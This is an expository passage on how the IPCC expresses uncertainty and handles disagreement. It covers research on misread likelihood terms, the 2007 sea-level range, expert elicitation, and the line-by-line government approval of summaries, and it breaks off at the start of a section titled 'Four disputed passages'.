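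Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, described the study's design and results to an IPCC meeting. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each, they gave their best estimate of the probability and the lowest and highest values they thought the sentence allowed. One randomly assigned group saw the sentences as published, with the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numerical range next to the term every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

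In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. IPCC authors use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 10% or less, but Mother Jones reports that the public put it at 41% on average.

This is partly arithmetic. If an author means 95%, a reader can overshoot by at most five points but can undershoot by 95, so even random misreadings pull the average towards the middle. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say “Not”*, reanalysed the 2009 data and found that negative wording, as in "unlikely", also made lay readers' estimates worse. The researchers found that only 26% of answers from the Australian and British samples were consistent with the IPCC's ranges, so careless answers and negative wording cannot be the whole explanation.

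When the range was printed beside the term, readers' estimates matched the IPCC's definitions significantly more often, readers distinguished better between the terms, and their answers varied less. These effects held across the samples. Speakers of different languages also interpreted the terms more similarly, which matters to the IPCC because its delegates must agree on one text and then read it in many translations.

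Budescu would also change the definitions. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) based new ranges on how American participants said they used the four terms in daily life. When the new ranges were checked against the Australian and British answers, consistency rose from 26% to around 40%. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage.

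This is an improvement, but more than half the answers still fell outside the new ranges. The improvement came from redefining the words to fit readers' interpretations more closely, and readers understood the sentences no better than before. Budescu also proposes ranges that do not overlap, with "likely" covering perhaps 60 to 85%. Authors who know only that a probability is at least 66% can use "likely" today, but they would have no word for it under his definitions. Changing the definitions would also make it harder to compare a "very likely" finding in a new report with one from 2021.

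Printing the numbers makes sentences a little longer but has none of the other drawbacks. The IPCC has nevertheless kept the percentages out of its running text. Its 2021 summary lists the terms and their ranges in a footnote, similar to the table given to the participants who understood the terms less well.

The experiments tested ordinary readers, but the IPCC writes its summaries for governments. Officials who work on climate policy probably know the scale better, but there is less reason to assume this of politicians. Kenny and Geese asked 100 UK members of parliament by when, according to the 2022 report, global emissions had to peak to keep warming within 1.5°C. Just under 15% chose the right answer, 2025, and the British public did equally well. Because the question was about a widely reported date, the result does not show how MPs would interpret "likely", but it does suggest that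 they do not read IPCC findings much more closely than their voters do.

The vocabulary also makes the summaries harder to read. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* (Amelung, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), whose four authors include a lead author of the IPCC's 2014 chapter on health, cites a linguistic analysis in which IPCC summaries scored even lower for readability than scientific papers. It attributes this to the repeated rounds of review, which encourage vague wording, and to the detail that traceable accounts require. It also cites research showing that people find a text less credible when it is hard to follow. A reader put off by several qualifiers in one sentence may trust the finding less than the IPCC's authors do.

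### Disputes over the scale

Many critics think confidence and likelihood are too easy to confuse, and the IPCC has contributed to the confusion. Its guidance for the 2007 assessment attached numbers to confidence levels, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The 2010 note removed the numbers but kept the words, so the same phrase means different things in reports from before and after that year. Sources also describe agreement differently. O'Reilly writes of agreement among experts, while the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods refers to agreement in the literature.

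The climate sensitivity finding shows that the two scales can convey different information. They are also connected, because authors can often choose how to divide their uncertainty between them. Given the same evidence, one team might offer a narrow range with medium confidence and another a wide range with high confidence. Both would be following the guidance, but a reader who looked only at the confidence levels would think the second team knew more.

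Even the meaning of the probabilities is open to dispute. Statisticians may treat a probability as a long-run frequency or as a degree of belief, and the IPCC's authors calculate likelihoods with methods based on each view. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, concludes that neither interpretation fits. He proposes that a likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, under some method of scoring that compatibility. If he is right, "very likely" findings are not guaranteed to be correct at least 90% of the time. People who plan flood defences will still use the figures as ordinary probabilities, so it would be worth checking how often such findings are wrong.

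The working groups still use the scale differently. Physical scientists can often derive a probability from measurements or repeated model runs. Authors writing about impacts may have a few dozen local studies that used different methods, and tend to give confidence levels instead. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticised a Working Group II summary that gave no numbers for such terms. In places the summary put "high confidence" after a general statement, which seemed to add little more than "we think that".

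Some of this variation is justified, since a probability would be false precision where the evidence cannot support one. The 2010 note was meant to let the groups choose different forms of statement by the same rules, but chapter teams have not applied those rules evenly. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, studied how authors interpreted the guidance in three special reports from 2018 and 2019. The reports continued a trend from earlier assessments towards using more confidence terms, which nobody can check against a failure rate.

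O'Reilly thinks governments are partly responsible for the growth in graded language. Delegates at the approval session ask authors how certain a statement is, so authors attach a rating in advance.

Another complaint is that authors often reach a rating by discussion alone, so a different team could not repeat the process and expect the same result. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, makes this point about research on how well climate policies have worked. Mastrandrea, who led the writing of the 2010 note, is a co-author. The paper proposes basing confidence levels on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for and appraise all the relevant studies by a method fixed beforehand. This would make ratings easier to trace, but somebody has to carry out the reviews first, and the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert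 Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) describes it as "impossible" for report authors to do them within an assessment. Some author teams have also rejected systematic reviews on the grounds that choosing the question and the studies involves subjective decisions too.

Grading also affects which findings reach the summary. The 2010 note discourages authors from presenting findings with low confidence, and O'Reilly argues that knowledge that does not fit the scale rarely counts as a "key finding". Her examples include Indigenous knowledge, close studies of single communities and research on what makes political or cultural change possible. Authors can also get a better rating by making a claim vaguer. They can more easily have high confidence that warming will affect harvests than that it will cut a particular crop by a tenth. Mastrandrea and colleagues foresaw this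 and warned against findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning", but each team has to judge when a finding has become too general.

This selection can reasonably be defended, because a summary of about forty pages cannot include everything and governments can do more with well-supported findings than with a list of doubts. The defence is weakest for improbable but disastrous outcomes. A levee designed for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise will be very different from one designed for the top. The 2007 sea-level projections excluded the possible rapid flow of ice sheets, though the authors noted the omission.

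Mastrandrea and colleagues responded by encouraging authors to report the tails of a distribution, the improbable values at either end. Risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so an unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one. The 2021 summary shows the effect of this advice, since it includes a statement that would have been excluded under a strict preference for well-supported findings. After projecting a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, it adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out because ice-sheet behaviour is so uncertain.

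Governments put off deciding whether to hold an expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points when they met in early 2025, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*.

The 2010 note still seems to be in force for the seventh assessment. The workshop paper of February 2026 cites it as the source for confidence ratings and mentions no successor. Members of the workshop's steering committee wrote the paper, and the IPCC has not endorsed it, but the IPCC's chair and his team edited it. Academics have suggested changes to the note. For example, participants in a University of East Anglia workshop raised the idea of revising the rules to suit different disciplines.

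The IPCC held a workshop partly to consider how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. It had planned the workshop for October 2025, before the authors' first meeting, because new procedures had proved harder to introduce once work was under way. The workshop took place in February 2026, six months after the authors were selected.

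## How disagreement among scientists is handled

A chapter team has to settle on one confidence level for each finding, but its members may read the same evidence differently. In a 2018 experiment, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether football referees showed more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. In the collection introduced by De Pryck and Hulme, Mike Hulme uses this result to argue that trained people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

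Since its first assessment, the IPCC has accepted that scientific consensus doesn't require unanimity. In the foreword to the 1990 report on physical science, John Houghton, who led the working group, acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". He still called the assessment an authoritative statement of the international scientific community's views, because most authors and reviewers agreed.

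### Three meanings of consensus

People use the word "consensus" for at least three situations:

- **Unanimity on a narrow claim.** Every expert, asked alone, would affirm it. The finding that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land comes close.
- **A text nobody objects to.** Some of those present may believe something else, but they let the wording stand.
- **A report that maps several positions.** Experts agree that the report describes their disagreement fairly, and go on disagreeing.

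A lack of objections to a text doesn't mean that everyone agrees with it. An author may think a range is too narrow but not worth another day of argument. Hulme cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who distinguishes what a group believes collectively from what its members believe individually. De Pryck observes that at the IPCC's approval sessions, delegates count as having agreed once nobody asks to speak.

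Matthijs Kouw and Arthur Petersen (2018) draw a related distinction between consensus in the singular and in the plural. In De Pryck's summary, people who seek a singular consensus converge on the most robust conclusions and lose some of the diversity of views, while those who seek a plural one try to balance the various perspectives so that everyone can accept the result. A document could achieve a plural consensus by mapping the different positions, but it could also do so with wording vague enough for everyone to read in their own way.

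The IPCC has never quite chosen between these aims. Its guidance for the sixth assessment asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views", but did not explain what that meant or how to do it. The historian Paul Edwards has described the result in two ways. In 1997, he and Stephen Schneider wrote of a "lowest common denominator" view, and in 2010 he wrote that the IPCC "brings controversy within consensus".

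Agreement is also better evidence in some cases than in others. Hulme takes three tests from the philosopher Boaz Miller: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence converge, and the experts come from diverse social backgrounds. The climate sensitivity estimate does well on convergence. A chapter that combines economics, ecology and anthropology will have difficulty meeting the first test, because those fields have different standards of evidence.

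### What the rules require and what teams do

The IPCC's written procedures favour mapping disagreement. In the first draft and at each revision, lead authors must identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, and give the arguments for them. Slides published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, quote a stricter rule, under which authors must record valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. If governments cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC principles require scientific differences to be recorded in the scientific document and differences over policy or procedure in the record of the meeting.

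Under these rules, the authors include a dissenting view only if they judge it valid or well supported, and they will often disagree with it themselves. The procedures also allow formal minority reports on the summaries, but Hulme says people rarely use them.

Researchers have rarely studied systematically how chapter teams reach agreement. The authors usually talk until they have a text they can all accept, which leaves them four main ways to deal with a dispute.

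| What authors do | Example | What readers of the summary may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the range | In 2013 they lowered the bottom of the likely range for climate sensitivity from 2 to 1.5°C | Which kinds of study support which values |
| Lower the confidence | In 2021 they had "low confidence" that the loss of Arctic sea ice makes weather further south more variable | Whether the evidence is thin or the experts are divided |
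| Describe the dispute | In 2013 they reported that one family of models projected up to twice as much sea-level rise as others, with no consensus on its reliability | How many experts take each side |
| Leave the matter out | In 2007 their warming projections omitted the carbon that thawing permafrost could release | That there is a dispute at all |

Not everyone takes an equal part in these discussions. *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study of how IPCC authors work, reports remarks that only half of an author team contributes meaningfully, "and you know which half". This may have been a minority view, but influential people held it. If much of a team does stay quiet, the lack of objections to a text is little evidence of what those members think.

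### The 2007 sea-level range

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise the world's seas by about 5 metres. In 2001 the IPCC thought the ice sheet would be stable until at least 2100, and gave a very uncertain estimate of how fast it might shrink after that. In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up within about five weeks. The floating shelf had been holding back the glaciers behind it, which then sped up. Ice-sheet models reproduced neither the break-up nor the acceleration. Parts of West Antarctica were also changing much faster than the models suggested.

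The authors of the next assessment therefore knew that their models were missing something, but had no established way to estimate it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, list four things they could have done:

1. Use the models anyway and warn readers about their limitations.
2. Make estimates by several simpler methods, and publish them all with a discussion of how credible each one was.
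3. Present the figures as a probable lower bound.
4. Calculate the parts they understood, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assume that the ice sheets would go on flowing into the sea at about the recent rate.

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level projection. The drafters had considered publishing several estimates, but the research was only just emerging and had not yet been peer reviewed. The report projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. A note in the table said that this range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text explained that there was "no consensus" on how large these might be. The summary did include a rough estimate of part of the omitted rise. If ice flow increased in proportion to warming, the top of the range would be 0.1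 to 0.2 metres higher, and larger values could not be excluded.

Even with the extra 0.2 metres, the upper figure was 0.79 metres, lower than the 0.88 metres in the 2001 report. The two ranges were calculated differently, but a reader who compared them would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, although the experts had become less sure.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and studied the IPCC's documents to find out how this happened. The IPCC authors they interviewed agreed that the new observations were the main cause. The report's new writing teams and new chapter structure made things worse. Nobody mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that the IPCC authors may have been right not to force an agreement, but think they could have published the range of possible numbers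 and openly stated their disagreement.

Working Group II, a different team in the same assessment, did roughly that for the longer term. It had medium confidence that 1 to 4°C of warming would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia, and it put the resulting sea-level rise at 4 to 6 metres or more. IPCC (2007) cites some of the physical science chapter's own sections for this. The two teams had much the same literature but handled the same doubt differently.

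The omission started an argument in the journal *Science*. *The Limits of Consensus*, by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), blamed the drive for consensus. *A closer look at the IPCC report*, by Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008), who had worked on the assessment, called this misleading and pointed to the warnings in the text. The critics replied that readers remember numbers and ignore the qualifications. In an interview for *Climate scientist questions consensus process* (Peck, 2007), Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and IPCC author, had already given the example of the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who was touring the United States and citing the published range as evidence that sea-level rise was no big deal.

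The interviews support what the assessment's writers say about their motives and what the critics say about the effect. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), the climatologist Judith Curry also makes a fair complaint about presentation, that the 2001 assessment was overconfident and the 2007 assessment did not spell out what had changed since.

Estimates rose quickly afterwards. In early 2010, RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, listed four broad assessments and several papers that found a rise of more than a metre by 2100 possible. The IPCC's 2013 report allowed for rapid ice flow and gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a collapse in parts of Antarctica could raise sea level above that range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. The low-confidence figure of nearly 2 metres in the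 2021 summary quantified the possibility that the 2007 table had left out.

### Whether assessments err towards caution

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level case is part of a pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Their argument has five steps:

1. When researchers compare IPCC projections with what happened later, they find more that were too low than too high.
2. Ordinary mistakes, or a simple fear of being wrong, would produce errors in both directions, so something must be pushing the estimates down.
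3. Scientists value restraint and dispassion, and therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one.
4. Critics outside science punish false alarms more than missed warnings.
5. Teams that need a shared text are more cautious than their members would be alone.

For the first step, they cite sea level, which rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the 2001 report had projected less than 2. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than in any model the IPCC assessed in 2007.

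The evidence for the third step comes from geology. Many palaeontologists resisted the theory that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, and one of them, Dale Russell, explained that his colleagues preferred whichever hypothesis caused "minimum astonishment". No industry had a stake in that debate, so outside pressure cannot explain the resistance.

NASA scientists came under outside pressure in 1992 after warning that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did appear in the Arctic in 2011.

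The fifth step matters most for how assessments are written, and has the least direct support. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports, but this was only his impression of what others thought. A survey by Benjamin Horton and colleagues (2014) offers a better comparison. Ninety sea-level experts gave a likely rise of 0.7 to 1.2 metres by 2100 under high emissions, well above the IPCC's 2013 range. But the experts chose whether to answer, and the more worried ones may have been more likely to respond.

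There is also a good deal of evidence against the view that IPCC assessments understate climate change, some of it in Brysse and colleagues' own paper. The IPCC's first assessment projected more warming and sea-level rise than occurred, and its later temperature projections were about right. In 2007 the IPCC judged that humans had "more likely than not" contributed to stronger tropical storms, but a later special report had only low confidence in this. The Himalayan glacier date greatly exaggerated how soon the glaciers would disappear. Brysse and colleagues also regret that the 2007 assessment made little use of an experiment that gave nearly a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 8°C. The 2021 assessment put the top of its very likely range at 5°C, so the 2007 team was probably right to be sceptical.

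Some of the original examples look different over a longer period. Arctic sea ice reached a record low in September 2012, and that record still stood in 2025. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) compared the IPCC's mid-1990s sea-level projection with thirty years of measurements. The projected rise of about 8 centimetres was close to the actual rise of about 9, but the projection had underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by about 2 centimetres.

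The second step is the weakest. Ocean warming, melting ice and sea level are closely connected, so an error in one carries over to the others. Five independent projections, each as likely to miss high as low, would all miss low by chance only once in 32 times, but if the five amount to only two independent cases, both would miss low a quarter of the time. Brysse and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis and accept that others are possible. Their hypothesis fits the history of ice-sheet projections well, but the record for IPCC findings in general is too short and too mixed to show a consistent lean.

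### Proposals for reporting disagreement

Oppenheimer and colleagues published *The Limits of Consensus* in the same year as the disputed range. They argued that the IPCC had already convinced governments that climate change was real, so consensus was "no longer as critical to governments as a full exploration of uncertainty". They wanted summaries to cover the more extreme possibilities, and authors to use other kinds of evidence where models were poor. They also proposed more short reports on particular risks, written by small groups or even competing teams. Full assessments might then be needed only once a decade, according to the long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*.

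Before 1985, ozone assessments relied on models that left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles. Most researchers had discounted these reactions, but they turned out to cause the ozone hole. The models had agreed with each other because they all omitted them.

Heffernan (2007) defended the IPCC's approach that October in an editorial, *Clarity on uncertainty*. She wrote that the IPCC's credibility depends on so many scientists agreeing, and that including highly tentative processes in the estimates could put that at risk. She also argued that a summary with every caveat would confuse its intended readers. Oppenheimer expected opponents of climate policy to exploit any open disagreement, but told Peck that the subject was mature enough to withstand it.

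*Discerning Experts* (2019), a book about assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet, found that scientists felt they had to speak with one voice, partly so that governments would take them seriously. In Scientific American, three of its authors explained how this can distort a result. If most experts think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100, everyone still accepts that 1 to 10 is possible. That becomes the consensus range, and the possibility of 100 is left out.

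They recommend no longer treating consensus as a goal. Authors should clearly state any agreement that emerges from the discussion, and otherwise explain who disagrees about what and why. They also want assessment bodies to experiment with other ways of forming a group judgement. Hulme goes further and suggests that voting, minority reports and formal surveys of experts may be the only way for the IPCC to keep its authority as it moves into more value-laden subjects. He compares assessments to courts and parliaments, whose decisions carry weight without unanimity.

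The comparison with courts is limited because people must obey a court, whereas a government can ignore an assessment, and a published minority view gives it an excuse. Competing teams would make an excuse even easier to find, since each government could cite the team it preferred. But leaving a dispute out of the numbers does not stop people from misusing them, as the 2007 range shows.

### Structured expert elicitation

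One way to report a disagreement in numbers is structured expert elicitation, in which organisers question experts individually under fixed rules and combine their answers by a formula. Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used it to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. They followed a method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, which works like this:

1. The organisers define each quantity exactly, for example how much ice flow from West Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C.
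2. They recruit the experts. Bamber and colleagues had 22, in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain.
3. The experts discuss the evidence together, but each answers alone. They give three numbers for each quantity: a middle value, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value with a 5% chance that it is higher.
4. They answer test questions from their own field in the same form. The organisers know the answers and the experts do not.
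5. The organisers score each expert on the test questions and give better performers more weight.
6. They average the experts' probabilities using those weights.

The scoring rewards experts who judge their own uncertainty accurately. With 20 test questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside the range between a well-calibrated expert's low and high values. If seven do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated one would do that badly only about once in 400 tests. Narrow ranges also earn a higher score, but only if they are accurate. Experts who do very badly get no weight.

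Averaging the experts' estimates keeps minority opinions in the result. If one expert sees a 1% chance that the ice sheets will add more than a metre to sea level and another sees a 19% chance, the combined figure with equal weights is 10%. If the second expert did better on the test and gets three times the weight, it is 14.5%. Two authors who had to agree on a sentence might well have left out the possibility of such a large rise.

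An earlier elicitation by Bamber and Willy Aspinall (2013) gave a middle estimate of 29 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84. The experts disagreed about whether the recent ice loss was a lasting trend or a natural fluctuation, a kind of disagreement that consensus texts tend to play down. The 2019 study found that uncertainty had grown since then.

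| Rise by 2100 | With 2°C of warming | With 5°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, middle estimate | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| Ice sheets, 5% chance of more than | 81 cm | 178 cm |
| All sources, middle estimate | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| All sources, 5% chance of more than | 126 cm | 238 cm |

Someone planning a flood barrier needs to know how far the true value might lie outside an IPCC likely range. The range does not show this, so it would be hard to get the 5% figures from it.

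The method has serious weaknesses, though. An expert who does well on test questions about measured quantities may be no better than anyone else at predicting the state of an ice sheet in 2100. With only twenty-two experts, a different selection could give different numbers. The experts have also read the same papers, so they could all make the same mistake, which no weighting would correct. In 2016, for instance, a prominent modelling study suggested that tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight and that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. That idea was still new when the workshops took place. Modelling published in 2024 found such a collapse less likely this century at Thwaites, one of the glaciers of most concern.

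An elicited number is also harder to argue with than a chapter. Readers who doubt the 238 centimetres can look at the individual answers, but they cannot trace the figure back to particular measurements, as they can with climate sensitivity. The IPCC's 2021 report dealt with this by keeping the elicitation out of its likely range and using it, along with the ice-cliff modelling, for the separate low-confidence projection.

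## How governments approve a summary line by line

When governments approve the summary, they can reopen disagreements that the authors have already settled. The authors bring a final draft to a plenary session, which usually lasts a week, or two weeks when the IPCC meets online. *The Politics of Approval*, which draws on interviews and observation of recent sessions, counts an average of 111 governments at the meetings that approve Synthesis Reports. Their delegates sit in alphabetical order by country and read the text on a screen. The chair sits on a podium with the authors who wrote the passage under discussion.

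After receiving governments' written comments, the authors have about two weeks to revise the draft, and they do much of the work at the venue. Delegates have often had little time to read the new version, which may reach them a day or only an hour before the session opens. Chairs time the release carefully, because governments can use extra time to prepare firmer objections, but a late release starts the week with complaints.

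### One sentence in March 2023

In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the Synthesis Report that closed the sixth assessment. One sentence in the draft gave the contribution of greenhouse gases to global warming and named carbon dioxide and methane in brackets. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) recorded what happened to it in plenary. The sentence took much the same route as the typical sentence in De Pryck's flowchart of the approval process.

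The chair opens each sentence for discussion, and the meeting approves it if nobody asks to speak. In this case, India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia asked to delete the brackets. Saudi Arabia has tried since 1990 to stop IPCC texts from singling out carbon dioxide, according to *The Politics of Approval*. IPCC chair Hoesung Lee warned delegates against revisiting text they had approved in an earlier report, and the United States also wanted to leave the sentence unchanged.

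Authors and delegates then look for wording that everyone can accept. New Zealand suggested replacing "and" between the two gases with "followed by". Togo and Niger liked this because it would help countries with limited resources decide what to tackle first. The authors accepted the change, but Saudi Arabia and China opposed it, pointing out that the two gases contribute differently over short and long periods.

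When a dispute goes on like this, the chair moves it out of the plenary. If only a few countries object, the chair usually calls a huddle, an informal meeting at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, which has its own room and can meet for days. Two government delegates run it, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and both must stay neutral. In either setting, the authors try out new wordings with the objecting governments. Delegates sometimes phone a minister or send home a photo of the text. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not attribute remarks in these groups to particular countries, so outsiders know much less about them than about the plenary.

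Lee sent the sentence to a huddle. By Tuesday afternoon its members had agreed to drop the brackets and give the exact contribution of each gas in a new footnote. When the plenary discussed the footnote, India wanted it to include how long each gas stays in the air, but an author replied that scientists have not agreed on a lifetime for carbon dioxide. The published footnote attributes 0.8°C of warming to carbon dioxide and 0.5°C to methane. It is more informative than the original brackets, but fewer people will read it.

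If the huddle had failed, the sentence would have gone back to the plenary still in dispute. The plenary can keep a sentence and record the disagreement if only a few governments still object at that stage, but delegates usually delete it if many do.

### Silence and recorded objections

The IPCC's principles require governments to use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus on a text but don't provide for a vote on the wording, so silence has to count as consent. This is faster than asking a hundred delegations to approve every line, but it means that delegates who are in another room or on a plane home are also counted as consenting.

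A government that will not stay silent can have its objection recorded in the summary, for example in a footnote, or in the minutes of the meeting. Most prefer the minutes because they do not want the summary to name them. In Interlaken, the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands asked to remove a figure on investment needs from the longer part of the Synthesis Report because governments had not approved it in an earlier session. China and Mexico replied that many developing countries wanted to keep it. The figure stayed, and the United States stated its opposition for the record.

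A single government therefore has less power to block text than the term "consensus" might lead readers to expect. It can delay a sentence for hours, but the others can eventually offer it a footnote that names it. Several governments acting together are much harder to work around. In Interlaken, France asked for a figure tracing the causes of warming from emissions to temperature, and fifteen other countries supported the request. Saudi Arabia, India and China objected, a huddle reached no agreement, and the figure was left out.

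### What the authors can refuse

The authors judge whether new wording agrees with the underlying report, so in effect they can veto it. De Pryck writes that changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In Interlaken, Iran wanted to add that natural causes also contribute to warming, and an author objected that the contribution of natural causes was minimal. Mexico and Chile asked for a reference to cutting black carbon, or soot, but the authors had no assessment of it for future scenarios. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" rating, Lee reminded the meeting that the authors decide such ratings.

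The same rule keeps out material too recent to appear in the chapters. Bolivia and South Africa wanted the summary to give greenhouse gas concentrations for 2021 instead of 2019, but it did not. At the 1990 session, Brazil brought a new study that disputed the report's account of tropical deforestation. Under today's rules, the authors would have good grounds to reject it.

The veto has two gaps. First, it does not cover deletion. Removing a true sentence does not make the summary contradict the chapters, so authors have no scientific ground for insisting that it stay. Second, De Pryck notes that authors come under strong pressure to compromise.

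The other gap is that sentences of different strength can be consistent with the same chapter. Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted the 2023 summary to say that solar and wind electricity was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions, but Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors offered a sentence saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than replacing them, and the plenary approved it. That sentence is accurate, but it doesn't mention solar, wind or fossil fuels.

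Governments also bargain over which accurate statements to include. Germany and others wanted to describe the limits of capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and storing it underground. Saudi Arabia said that any such context should include the benefits, and proposed quoting a whole paragraph from an earlier summary. The authors agreed to put it in a footnote. In another exchange, Saudi Arabia warned that it would want matching language on the feasibility of solar power if the text described the barriers to removing carbon dioxide from the air.

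### What changes between the draft and the final text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts with final texts, whereas most accounts of approval come from participants who remember the worst nights of negotiation. It covers the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014, and counts the words in the draft that governments reviewed and in the final version, excluding figures and tables. Every summary grew, by between 17% (the 2007 summary on impacts) and 53% (the 2007 summary on cutting emissions). These figures include the IPCC authors' own revisions before the plenary, so they overstate the growth during the plenary itself.

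For the 2014 summary on impacts, the researchers also had the version that the authors took into the plenary. They divided the differences between the drafts into 886 revisions, each the smallest change that had its own reason, and assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Mach coded the revisions and checked the coding in a second pass. Freeman then reviewed it, and the two resolved their disagreements.

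The authors made 598 of the revisions, about two-thirds, before the session began. The other 288, made in plenary, accounted for nearly half of the added length and served different purposes.

| Purpose of revision | Share before the plenary | Share in the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
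| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

Delegates evidently spent much of their time asking for examples and for a clearer link to policy. They approved three long tables fairly quickly, perhaps because authors could satisfy a government by adding an entry.

Mach and colleagues also followed some politically sensitive passages through the process. Most of them grew faster than the summaries around them.

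| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| The apparent slowdown in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Total carbon emissions and policy targets (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic costs of climate change (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change, impacts summary (2014) | 445 | 593 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change, Synthesis Report summary (2014) | 156 | 0 |
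| International cooperation on cutting emissions (2014) | 677 | 233 |

The two boxes dealt with the same article of the climate treaty in the same year. One grew by a third and the other was dropped, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. Mach and colleagues point to how a session goes and how well its chairs manage it.

Heavy cutting was unusual. In six of the eight summaries, delegates and authors removed between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. The exceptions were the 2007 summary on impacts, where they removed 47 per 100 added, and the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, where they removed 33. Both went through unusually tense plenaries. Tension may have led to the cuts, or heavily rewritten drafts may have annoyed the delegates, and the study does not establish which.

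The readability results contradict a 2015 analysis by Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues, which found that summaries often became harder to read after approval. That analysis scored readability by word and sentence length, and its text files included the strings of chapter references that readers skip. Without those references, scores improved after approval for four summaries and worsened for the other four. Mach and colleagues added five measures from linguistics and found that most summaries linked their ideas more explicitly after approval. On several measures, the approved summaries were as readable as professionally edited ones from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment. Their main weakness was abstract, jargon-heavy vocabulary.

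Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the working group that wrote the 2014 report on impacts, and Mach and Mastrandrea had helped edit it. Field calls the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The researchers' involvement helped them identify the reason for a change, but it also meant that they were classifying revisions they had helped to make. A more basic limitation is that "degree of qualification" could cover adding a caveat or removing one, and no category was for weakening a finding. The study shows that most revisions had ordinary editorial purposes, but it cannot show whether the final text claimed more or less than the draft.

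### Four disputed passages

In 1995, the draft summary on physical science referred to an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Governments meeting in Madrid settled on "discernible". This weakened the claim from an influence large enough to matter to one that could be detected, which was easier to defend with the evidence then available.

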